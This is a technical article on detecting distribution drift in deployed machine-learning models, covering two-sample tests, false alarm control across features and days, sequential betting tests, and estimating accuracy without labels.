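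*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) gives a sensible rule for choosing between tests. The tester sets the significance level according to how serious a false alarm would be, then picks the test with the most power at that level. A domain classifier can do well by this rule when there is plenty of data, because it is trained to find any difference between the samples, but this means it may also detect a trivial one. If a new version of the camera software compresses files slightly more, for example, the classifier may separate the samples perfectly from the compression alone.

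### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the numbers jointly without training a model. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. Rabanser and colleagues use

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

The score is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between items in the combined sample. The squared MMD is then

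MMD² = average κ within reference + average κ within production − 2 × average κ between the samples

The averages within each sample exclude each item's comparison with itself. Without drift, a production item is as similar to a reference item as to another production item, so MMD² is close to zero.

Suppose the only feature is brightness, with values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the reference sample and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in production. The median distance is 3. The average similarity is 0.454 within each sample and 0.088 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.454 + 0.454 − 2 × 0.088 = 0.73.

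A permutation test shows whether that value is unusual. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "production" are arbitrary, so the tester can reassign them and recalculate MMD². There are 70 ways to split eight items into two labelled groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped give a value as high as 0.73, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With larger samples there are too many splits to try them all, so the tester uses perhaps 1,000 random ones.

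MMD's main practical drawback is that it compares every pair of items. Two samples of 1,000 items each have about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 have about 200 million.

### Which reductions worked in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test sets, then altered only the test set. The changes included adding Gaussian noise, making adversarial alterations, removing images from one class, and rotating, shifting and enlarging images. They applied the noise and image transformations at three strengths, and most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran each detector on between 10 and 10,000 test images at the 5% significance level and averaged the results over five random splits.

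They learned the reductions from the training images but compared the test images with the validation images. This separation is worth copying because a model is usually more confident on images it trained on, so using those as the reference sample could cause a false alarm.

Four of the reductions produced 32 numbers per image. Principal components analysis (PCA) keeps the combinations of pixels that vary most, and a random projection mixes the pixels with random weights. The other two used an autoencoder, a network designed to compress an image and rebuild it. One version was trained, and the other had random weights. The remaining reductions used the label classifier, a ResNet-18 that recognises the ten classes, and took either its ten softmax outputs (the predicted probabilities) or just its predicted class.

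The table shows the share of shifts detected, averaged over both datasets and all the simulated changes.

| Reduction | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA | KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
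| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Softmax outputs | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| None (raw pixels) | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | Not run |

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best overall, which is convenient because any deployed classifier already calculates them. Lipton and colleagues had proved that comparing a classifier's outputs is enough to detect label shift if its confusion matrix is invertible. In the experiments, the method also detected many shifts that the proof doesn't cover.

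It is less clear whether reduction helps in general. With 1,000 images, KS tests on raw pixels were within two points of those on PCA or either autoencoder, and with 10,000 they beat those on three of the four general-purpose reductions. Reduction by itself therefore helped little except in very small samples. The softmax outputs probably did better because the classifier had learned which features distinguish the objects.

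Predicted classes did much worse than softmax outputs because they discard confidence. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction is still "cat", so the chi-squared test can't detect the change.

The size of the change mattered more than the choice of method. These are the detection rates for softmax outputs with KS tests.

| Strength of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
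|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The detector caught large shifts more than half the time with only 20 images, but needed about 10,000 to do the same for small shifts. The table's "small" row combines very different cases. With 10,000 images, the detector found 93% of the slight rotations and movements and 70% of the cases with images missing from one class, but only 10% of the cases with faint noise. An operator therefore needs to know which changes to expect before using this table to choose a sample size.

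Detection also depends on the fraction of inputs affected. When 10% of the images had changed, the detection rate first passed 50% at 1,000 images, compared with 50 images when half had changed.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested MNIST's standard split into training and test images, which researchers had long treated as random, and found a shift. They ranked images by how confidently the domain classifier assigned them to the test set, and many of the top-ranked images were sixes. Sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A KS comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers checked whether the shift was harmful and found that it was not, but the same ranking can help an operator find out what changed after an alarm.

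### Small windows of aerial images

Open-source monitoring libraries now include most of these tests. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared detectors from two of these libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and used two others as shifted data. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the harder of the two. The detectors compared the features just before the network's last layer in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images.

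Larger windows generally improved detection. On the harder collection, Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test, which sums the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. NannyML's detector based on Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two binned distributions, missed most of the shift in small windows and improved as they grew. The shift was large because every image in the shifted windows came from another collection, so these results fit the earlier finding that a few dozen inputs can reveal a large shift.

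Almansour and Tonguz compare the window detectors by the share of shifted windows each one flags. That share can't establish which detector is best, because a detector that flagged every window would score 100%. An operator choosing between libraries should also run each detector on windows of normal data and compare power at the same false alarm rate. The same test can also behave differently in two libraries. In this study, Alibi-Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's.

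Collecting the images also adds time, which the study's timings don't include. A drone that takes a picture every two seconds fills a window of 16 images in about half a minute and a window of 64 in more than two minutes.

### Why small shifts defeat detectors that score single images

Anomaly detectors avoid that wait by scoring each image as it arrives, but they are much weaker on small shifts. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 out-of-distribution detectors and 12 anomaly detectors on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. The out-of-distribution detectors separated shifted images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.59, and the anomaly detectors with 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.55. The best detector reached 0.87 on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R,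 a much larger shift.

A detector that separates single images poorly can still detect a shift across a window of images. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both samples, an AUROC of 0.585 means that their averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing the average scores of about 170 images from each sample would detect the shift 80% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.55, about 500 images from each sample would be needed. The individual images still look ordinary, so the operator can't use the test to decide which ones to reject.

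Gabetni and colleagues got much better results when the detector could learn from a pool of unlabelled production images. Their method, S-PUNA, starts with the pool images closest to and farthest from the reference images, extends both groups to neighbouring images step by step, and then trains a classifier to separate the two groups. When half the pool was shifted, the AUROC for small shifts was 0.98. But training on one kind of shift was of limited help in detecting others. A detector trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions had an average AUROC of only 0.64 on three other kinds of shift.

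They also found that features from the middle layers of a vision network separated shifted images better than features from its last layers, which concentrate on the object's class. Detectors that used the network's final class scores were among the weakest. Softmax outputs did well in *Failing Loudly*, but on a different task. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full distributions of ten outputs over many images, while these detectors reduced each image to one score and judged it alone. Its simulated shifts were also often strong enough to change the classifier's predictions. Middle layers are better for detecting subtle changes in the images, and softmax outputs are better for detecting changes in the classifier's predictions.

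### Drift in text embeddings

Text is usually reduced to an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers produced by a language model. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) compared research abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the two-sample tests they tried reliably distinguished the two groups at moderate sample sizes. This is a favourable case because GPT-4 wrote every abstract in one sample, whereas ordinary drift may affect a few per cent of messages.

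One test finds each reference text's nearest neighbour in the combined sample and counts how many of these neighbours are also reference texts. With n₁ reference texts among n texts in total, the expected count without drift is n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1), or about 125 for two samples of 250. A much higher count suggests the samples occupy different regions.

On the embeddings, the cut-off from the test's formula did not keep the false alarm rate at the intended 5%. Setting the cut-off by shuffling the labels (permutation), as in the MMD example, brought the rate close to 5% and kept most of the test's power. Permutation is therefore the better choice for high-dimensional embeddings, unless testers have checked the formula on normal data.

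Zakharov and colleagues also drew samples of 250 from artificial distributions with up to 2,500 dimensions, and found that no test was best for every kind of change. MMD and Hotelling's test, which compares averages, had the most power when the average moved. The new test did best when the production data became more spread out, while an older nearest-neighbour test that counts matches in both samples lost almost all its power.

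That failure arises because, in high dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a widely scattered production item is usually a reference item, since the reference items lie closer to the centre. The older test then counts about 250 matches among the reference items and none among the production items, which is almost exactly the total expected without drift. By the same reasoning, the new test should miss production data that become less varied, because its count falls and it raises an alarm only when the count is high. The experiments included only wider production samples. Running the new test again with the samples swapped, and correcting for running two tests, would cover both cases.

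### Drift in prompts sent to language models

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured drift in WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. Their clearest measure was MAUVE, which clusters text embeddings and compares how two samples are distributed among the clusters. It is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones.

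MAUVE averaged 0.96 between two random samples of prompts, which shows how far below 1 the score falls by chance. It averaged 0.61 between groups of users who differed in when they started and how much they wrote, 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between places such as California and Paris.

The very low score for places may partly reflect differences in language and the habits of a few heavy users, rather than large differences in what people in different cities want. Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, yet one of their examples from Paris is in French. They also found that heavy users often repeat a template, so if a few such users supply much of a city's data, the score partly measures differences between individuals. Limiting the number of prompts per user would reduce this problem.

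Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, hardly differed from its value for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts were hard to predict. A monitor based on perplexity could therefore miss a large change in what users ask for.

Comparing whole windows also helps when each prompt looks normal. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries to train a copy on its answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats this as a change in the distribution of traffic and compares windows of query embeddings with ordinary traffic, because weak differences can add up over many plausible queries.

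Some operators can't store or inspect prompts for privacy reasons. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that monitors structured attributes of each prompt instead of its text. The system runs in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The operator can learn only how those attributes changed, and they have to be chosen in advance.

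*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. For example, if the share of medical notes that mention a video appointment rises from 10% to 20%, a test for that one topic, with 200 notes in each sample, detects the rise about 80% of the time. If the monitor checks 100 topics and corrects for the number of tests, the chance that the test for that topic detects the same rise drops to about 25%.

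Their monitors are designed to avoid this loss by learning from past data which difference to look for next. Some learn from embeddings, while others use a language model to propose concepts, such as blurrier images, and check new items against them. On three real datasets, including one from software that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false alarm rate. The monitors that used proposed concepts were fastest when the shift involved a few things people can easily name, and they also gave the operator a readable description of the change.

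### What each representation can miss

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same two-sample test can give different results on different representations of the data. A result of "no drift" therefore applies only to the representation the monitor tested.

| What the monitor compares | A change it can miss |
|---|---|
| Each raw feature separately | A new relation between features |
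| PCA components | A faint pattern, such as a watermark, in pixels that normally vary little |
| Random projections | A small shift: reducing 3,072 independent values to 32 keeps about a tenth of its length |
| Softmax outputs | A new kind of object that the classifier confidently mistakes for a familiar one |
| Predicted classes | A fall in confidence that doesn't alter the predicted class |
| Features from the last layers | A change in lighting or texture that the network has learned to ignore |
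| Domain classifier | A subtle change when there are few examples to learn from |
| Text embeddings | A small difference in wording with a large effect, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg |
| Chosen attributes or concepts | Anything outside the list |

For an image classifier, it is reasonable to test both the softmax outputs and the features from a middle layer, each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the total false alarm rate at or below 5%. The operator also has to keep the network that produces the features fixed. If an update changes the embedding model, all the embeddings may shift even though the texts are the same, so the operator needs to re-embed the reference sample with the new version.

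Before release, the operator can test the chosen monitor on a few hundred windows of normal data, each the same size as the windows it will check in use. The share of unchanged windows that trigger an alarm estimates the false alarm rate. With 400 independent windows and a true rate of 5%, the estimate has a margin of about two points either way. The operator then adds the expected faults, such as blur in a tenth of the images or a new topic in 5% of the messages, and runs the monitor again. If it detects the blur in only 30% of the windows, the operator needs a larger window or a different representation.

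## Running a drift detector every day without constant false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, but a monitor that checks 14 features every day runs 420 tests a month. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K tests at level α is

1 − (1 − α)^K

Testing 14 features a day at the 5% level gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day, or a false alarm about every other day. Dividing the level by 14 lowers that chance to about 5% a day. But the chance also grows with the number of days, and over 30 days it is still 79%.

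People stop reading alerts from a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Meta that notified an engineer whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced the notifications and eventually abandoned the method.

### Thirty simulated days without drift

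*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) counts false alarms from five detectors on the Adult Income data, which are census records with 14 features. Each simulated day had a batch of 50 to 500 records from the same distribution as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI) used ten equal-frequency bins and a cut-off of 0.2. The table compares the average number of days with a PSI alarm, over five repetitions, with the number predicted from the chi-square distribution for PSI, assuming that the 14 features are independent and that any one of them can set off the alarm.

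| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | Below 0.1 |
| 250 | 0.4 | Below 0.1 |

The law explains the daily alarms with batches of 50 records, but not the alarms on 29 days with batches of 100 or on 12 days with batches of 150. Sparse bins may account for the rest, since several features, such as country of origin, are categorical and have rare values. A value that makes up 2% of the reference sample is missing from about 13% of batches of 100. If the software replaces the zero share with 0.0001, that value alone adds 0.105 to PSI, more than half the cut-off.

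Singh recommends PSI only for batches of more than about 200 records, but that minimum depends on the cut-off. Under the chi-square law, the false alarm rate depends on the batch size multiplied by the cut-off, so an operator using a cut-off of 0.1 would need about 400 records for the same false alarm rate.

The experiment is weaker evidence on correcting for multiple tests. Singh ran three other detectors (KS tests, MMD and LSDD, which compares estimated densities) with and without a Bonferroni correction. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but every count in the appendix is the same with and without it. The corrected significance level is also wrong, because it is given as 0.007 and should be 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

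Even the supposedly uncorrected counts look too low. MMD runs one joint test a day, so at the 5% level it should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but it averaged 0.2 across the ten batch sizes. A level of 0.007 would give about 0.2, so both sets of runs may have used the corrected level. The experiment therefore doesn't strengthen the case for correction, which rests on the arithmetic above.

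Singh also shifted the age feature gradually over ten days. The next table shows the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Age shifted by 5 years | By 10 years | By 20 years | Days to first alarm, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 90% | 2.0 |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 84% | 2.6 |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Domain classifier | 0% | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |
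| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

The detectors had different false alarm rates, so this isn't a fair ranking. MMD's complete failure may come from the scale of the features. The Adult data include a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh doesn't mention rescaling. Without rescaling, the distances between records depend almost entirely on that weight, and a 20-year change in age hardly affects them.

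### Correcting for many features

The Bonferroni correction holds whether or not the features are independent, but it becomes very strict when there are many. Some datasets at Meta have tens of thousands of features. With 10,000 features, each test would need a significance level of 0.000005.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. Ba recommends it for monitoring many features at once. It has three steps:

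1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × α/K.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and flag the features with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose the four smallest p-values among 14 features are 0.001, 0.008, 0.010 and 0.013, and the rest are above 0.10. The first four Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143. Bonferroni applies the first limit to every feature and flags only one. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all four, even though the second p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth is below its limit and the method also flags every feature with a smaller p-value.

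On a day when no feature has changed, every flag is false, so the procedure has the same 5% chance of a false alarm as Bonferroni with independent features. On days of real drift, it identifies more of the changed features than Bonferroni does. Ba suggests testing every feature, then measuring the size of the change only in those the procedure flags.

When features are correlated, one logging fault can set off dozens of alarms at once. To address this, Shankar and colleagues built GATE, which groups correlated features, tracks statistics for each group, and records which features belong to it so that an engineer can find the broken one. In a case study on Instagram data, GATE's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was on average 2.1 times that of the baseline. The researchers counted an alarm as correct only if a model retrained on the day's data then performed worse, which is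 a stricter standard than checking whether the inputs had changed.

### Correcting for many days

Monitoring has no planned end, so there is no fixed number of tests by which to divide the allowed false-alarm rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated monitoring without a correction, using an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

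They also tried dividing the error allowance over an endless series of looks, giving look number i a level of

(6/π²) × α / i²

These levels add up to α. With α at 5%, the first day gets a level of 3%, the thirtieth 0.003% and the last day of the first year 0.00002%. A monitor with this schedule could detect almost nothing by the time drift became likely.

Most operators can choose a significance level by deciding how many false alarms they are willing to investigate. The average run length is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a daily test at the 5% level, it is 20 days. For one false alarm a year across 14 features, each test needs a level of 1/(365 × 14), or about 0.0002.

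The stricter level makes each daily test less likely to detect real drift. If a lasting shift in one feature would set off a test at the 5% level on 80% of days, it would set off a test at the 0.0002 level on only about 18% of days. However, the test is repeated every day while the shift lasts, so the probability of at least one alarm within eight days is again about 80%. To have that probability on the first day, the operator would need about 2.7 times as many records in each test.

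### How long the window should be

A larger window supplies those extra records, which is why larger windows generally did better in the aerial-image tests by Almansour and Tonguz. But after a change, the window contains both old and new data until it has refilled. After one day, only a seventh of a weekly window comes from the new distribution.

A week of data detects a lasting change in an average with about 2.6 times the signal-to-noise ratio of one day's data, because the ratio grows with the square root of the sample size. But if a fault lasts only one day, the weekly window reduces the ratio to 38% of what a daily window would give. An operator who wants to catch both can run a daily and a weekly window and split the allowance for false alarms between them.

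Some monitors move the window forward by one item at a time, so consecutive tests share nearly all their data. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) point out in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* that this makes false alarms most likely soon after the first window fills. If the early tests raise no alarm, the later ones probably won't either, so a single fixed threshold gives an unknown and usually lower false alarm rate from then on.

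Their remedy is to simulate the thresholds from the reference sample. For a window of W items and a target of one false alarm every 500 steps, it works like this:

1. Remove 2W − 1 random items from the reference sample and treat them as a short stream of new data.
2. Slide the window along that stream and record the test statistic at each step. Repeat this thousands of times with different random items.
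3. Set the first threshold at the value that 1 in 500 of the simulated streams exceed.
4. Discard the streams that exceeded it, set the next threshold from the ones that remain, and continue for W thresholds. The last one applies from then on.

With 1,000 reference items, windows of 25 and target run lengths from 128 to 1,024 steps, two earlier methods typically missed the target by 15% to 25%, while thresholds set by simulation missed it by about 1%. This better calibration did not slow detection for detectors based on MMD. However, the simulation draws reference items in random order, so it leaves out any daily or weekly pattern in the real stream.

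### Which data to compare with

An operator can compare new data with a fixed sample, with a recent period that moves forward, or with everything seen so far.

The last option has a flaw that Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, call contamination. After a change, shifted items join the reference sample, so later shifted items look less unusual. If the reference starts with 50 items and the change comes immediately, half the reference is shifted after 50 more items. A moving reference, such as the previous month's data, can have the same problem, and it can also miss slow drift, as the earlier PSI example showed.

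A fixed reference avoids contamination, but any error in it affects every day's comparison. If the reference happens to contain slightly too many young people, for example, every new batch will look slightly too old. When the reference is no larger than a daily batch, a false alarm at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of repeating the next day, so waiting for two alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to. Making the reference ten times the size of a batch mostly removes the problem.

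In the extreme case, the reference set has only one item. If the tests were independent, ten new items would all be larger than that item with probability 1 in 1,024. The true probability is 1 in 11, because each of the eleven items is equally likely to be the smallest.

A fixed reference also goes out of date. If a company starts selling in a second country, a detector that still uses only customers from the first country as its reference will raise an alarm every day. Once someone has investigated and accepted the change, the operator should choose a new reference sample, record the date and keep the original as a second reference.

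Weekly and yearly patterns need their own baselines. Shankar and colleagues note that people use Meta's products differently at weekends and at night, and that shopping days such as Black Friday temporarily raise many features. They describe a simple moving range for a daily statistic Q, such as a feature's mean:

average of the last 7 values of Q ± z × (standard deviation of those 7 values)

Suppose 50% of visits come from phones on weekdays and 60% at weekends. Over a normal week the average is about 53% and the standard deviation about 4.5 points, so with z = 2 the range is roughly 44% to 62%. Normal weekends no longer cause alarms, but the detector also misses a fault that raises the share to 60% on a Tuesday.

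Comparing a Tuesday with earlier Tuesdays would reveal a fault that day, but collecting data from eight Tuesdays takes two months. Shankar and colleagues instead compare each new day with summaries of individual past days, so a normal Saturday can match last Saturday even though it differs from the weekly average. An unusual Tuesday that resembles a Saturday can still pass, so the operator should label each day by weekday when the weekly pattern is strong. For Black Friday, the detector needs data from last year's Black Friday, or someone has to expect the alarm.

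### Setting the threshold on quiet days

The formulas above assume independent records, well-filled bins and stable conditions, and production data often violate all three. Replaying past data shows how the detector behaves in practice. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) does this with data pipelines at Microsoft. The algorithm receives a series of past runs and then the real next run. Any alarm counts as false, because engineers would have caught and fixed nearly all the real faults. A manual check of a sample found no real faults.

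An operator can set the alarm level by replaying, say, 300 past days that had no known incident. The days should include weekends and holidays, and the detector should run exactly as it will in use, with the same windows and reference. For each day, the operator records the smallest p-value among all the features. Setting the alarm level at the third-smallest of those 300 values gives about one false alarm in 100 days. This accounts for correlated features without a formula, because the replayed days contain the same correlations.

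The operator should then check the threshold on quiet days that were not used to set it. Even if the detector raises no alarms in 200 such days, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% a day, or one false alarm every 67 days. If some of the "quiet" days contained unnoticed drift, the threshold will be too strict to detect similar drift later.

### Tests that allow a look after every item

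Some tests keep their false alarm guarantee no matter how often someone checks the result. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, build one as a betting game. In each round, a random draw determines whether the next item comes from the reference or the production sample. A classifier predicts which sample the item came from, and the player bets on that prediction.

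Suppose the player starts with 1 and always stakes 20% of the current amount. A correct guess multiplies the money by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. After right, wrong, right, right, the player has 1 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.38. If the two distributions are the same, every guess has a 50% chance of being right and the average multiplier is 1, so no way of playing makes money on average.

Ville's inequality implies that a player who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises an alarm when the player's total reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test, even when checking after every item.

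If there is drift and the classifier is right 60% of the time, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020

per item. Since ln 20 is 3.0, the player reaches 20 after about 150 items on average. For an 80% chance of detection, the game needs about 220 items, compared with roughly 155 for an ordinary test that the operator may look at only once. The extra items are the cost of being free to look at any time.

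With 55% correct guesses, a 20% stake produces no growth because the losses cancel the gains. A 10% stake produces growth, but takes about 600 items to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore adjust the stake as results arrive. The classifier can also keep learning, as long as it makes each guess before seeing the answer. They proved that the test will eventually detect the difference if the classifier is better than chance.

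A long period without drift makes later drift slower to detect. With a 20% stake and no drift, the money typically shrinks to about 0.00004 after 500 items. If drift then begins and the classifier is right 60% of the time, the money takes about 650 more items to reach 20.

Monitors for long streams avoid this by starting a new game at every step and adding up the money in all of them. Zhou and colleagues use this design, with the update

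M_new = (1 + M_old) × (1 + stake × return)

The added 1 is the new game's starting money. The guarantee changes from a small chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average run length (the number of steps before a false alarm) of at least the threshold. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 steps. To limit false alarms to about one a year at 200 steps a day, the threshold has to be 73,000. At 60% correct guesses, a game that begins when the drift does would reach that threshold in about 560 steps, so detection would take less than three days on average.

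In the version by Zhou and colleagues, the return is a new item's score minus the average score in a separate calibration set of normal items. The false alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, but sets of 30 items worked well in their experiments. They also tested the method on drafts of clinical notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the software's model. Such monitoring is useful because vendors often update these products without announcing it.

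Kuang and Xia obtain an exact guarantee with a fixed reference of any size. They rank each new item among the n reference items, which leaves n + 1 possible positions. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next item falls in position j is

(1 + number of earlier new items in position j) / (n + t)

where t counts the new items, including the next one. This formula accounts for the repeated errors of a fixed reference, such as the 1 in 11 above, so bets against it are fair.

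The test used CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 and a score for how uncertain a classifier was about each image. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of trials.

| Clean reference images | Exact formula, fixed reference | Growing reference | Earlier fixed-reference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

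The earlier method was slow because it allows cautiously for errors in the reference. In simulations with 1,000 reference items, the exact formula had a much smaller advantage, needing 10% to 42% fewer items than either alternative. The version in the table bets on whether scores move up or down, and it almost never detected changes that only widened the spread or fattened both tails. A second version, which bets on distance from the middle, nearly always detected them. Splitting the starting money between the two versions covers both kinds of change and slows detection only slightly.

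A small reference sample also limits how often any such test can detect a shift. Kuang and Xia proved this for a normally distributed score that moves by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference items, no test with a 5% false-alarm guarantee for every possible distribution can detect the shift more than 72% of the time, however long it runs. With 100 items, the limit is above 99.9%.

These guarantees assume that normal items all come from one distribution. If weekends differ from weekdays, a test calibrated on weekdays may correctly detect a difference on the first Saturday. The operator therefore has to remove the weekly pattern first, for example by ranking Saturday's items only against those from earlier Saturdays.

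## Finding out whether a shift is hurting the model

A drift detector can correctly detect a change in the inputs even when the model works as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues showed this with COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects. Their reference images showed the objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new images showed them from 180° to 355°. The tests detected this change and correctly found none when the angles were shuffled. But the unseen angles did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so withdrawing the classifier after the alarm would not have helped.

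Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, points out that the same drift can be almost harmless for one model and damaging for another, because drift matters most when it moves the inputs in a direction that changes the model's output steeply. Suppose a credit model adds 3 points to an applicant's risk score for each late payment and 0.1 for each year of age. One more late payment per applicant then moves the average score 30 times as far as one more year of age. Even a large change in the scores may be harmless, though, since the new applicants may really be riskier.

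Some methods for judging whether a shift is hurting the model need no new labels, but they all rely on an assumption about the shift (see the first section). Methods that use a few labels, or labels that arrive late, can avoid most of those assumptions.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it chooses. If that average is 90%, the model should be right about 90% of the time. But many neural networks are overconfident, and usually more so after a shift.

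Average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues, uses labelled validation data to correct for this. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 validation items right, and its confidence on the ten items is 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.52. The operator sets the threshold at 0.70 so that the share of items above it matches the model's accuracy of 80%. If 6 of 10 new items exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 60%. A real application would use hundreds or thousands of items.

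The eight items above the threshold don't have to be the eight that the model got right. One confident mistake and one hesitant correct answer cancel out, as this identity shows:

ATC estimate − true accuracy = share of items that are wrong and above the threshold − share that are right and below it

On the validation data the two shares are equal by construction. ATC is accurate on new data only if they stay equal.

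Garg and colleagues calibrated the model's confidence on validation data, then compared ATC with average confidence and with a disagreement method. The disagreement method trains the same network twice with different random seeds and uses the rate at which the two copies disagree as its estimate of the error rate. The table gives the average absolute error of each method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

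| Shift | Average confidence | Two copies of the network | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon, reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| The same classes, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
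| 26 classes of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

ATC did best in every row, but its error varied widely. On new subgroups, such as dog breeds absent from the training data, its estimates were off by 14 to 20 points on average. Even an error of 2.5 points is too large for an operator who can tolerate a 3-point drop in accuracy and needs to know whether the drop is 2 points or 4. ATC is more useful for detecting a large drop on familiar kinds of input than for confirming that a small one is acceptable.

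### When the model is confidently wrong

ATC fails most seriously when confidence stays high on wrong answers. Suppose 8 of 10 new items score above the confidence threshold, but the model is wrong on three of those and on both items below it. ATC estimates 80% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 50%. Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case in which ATC overestimates accuracy because the clearest examples of each class have disappeared from the new data.

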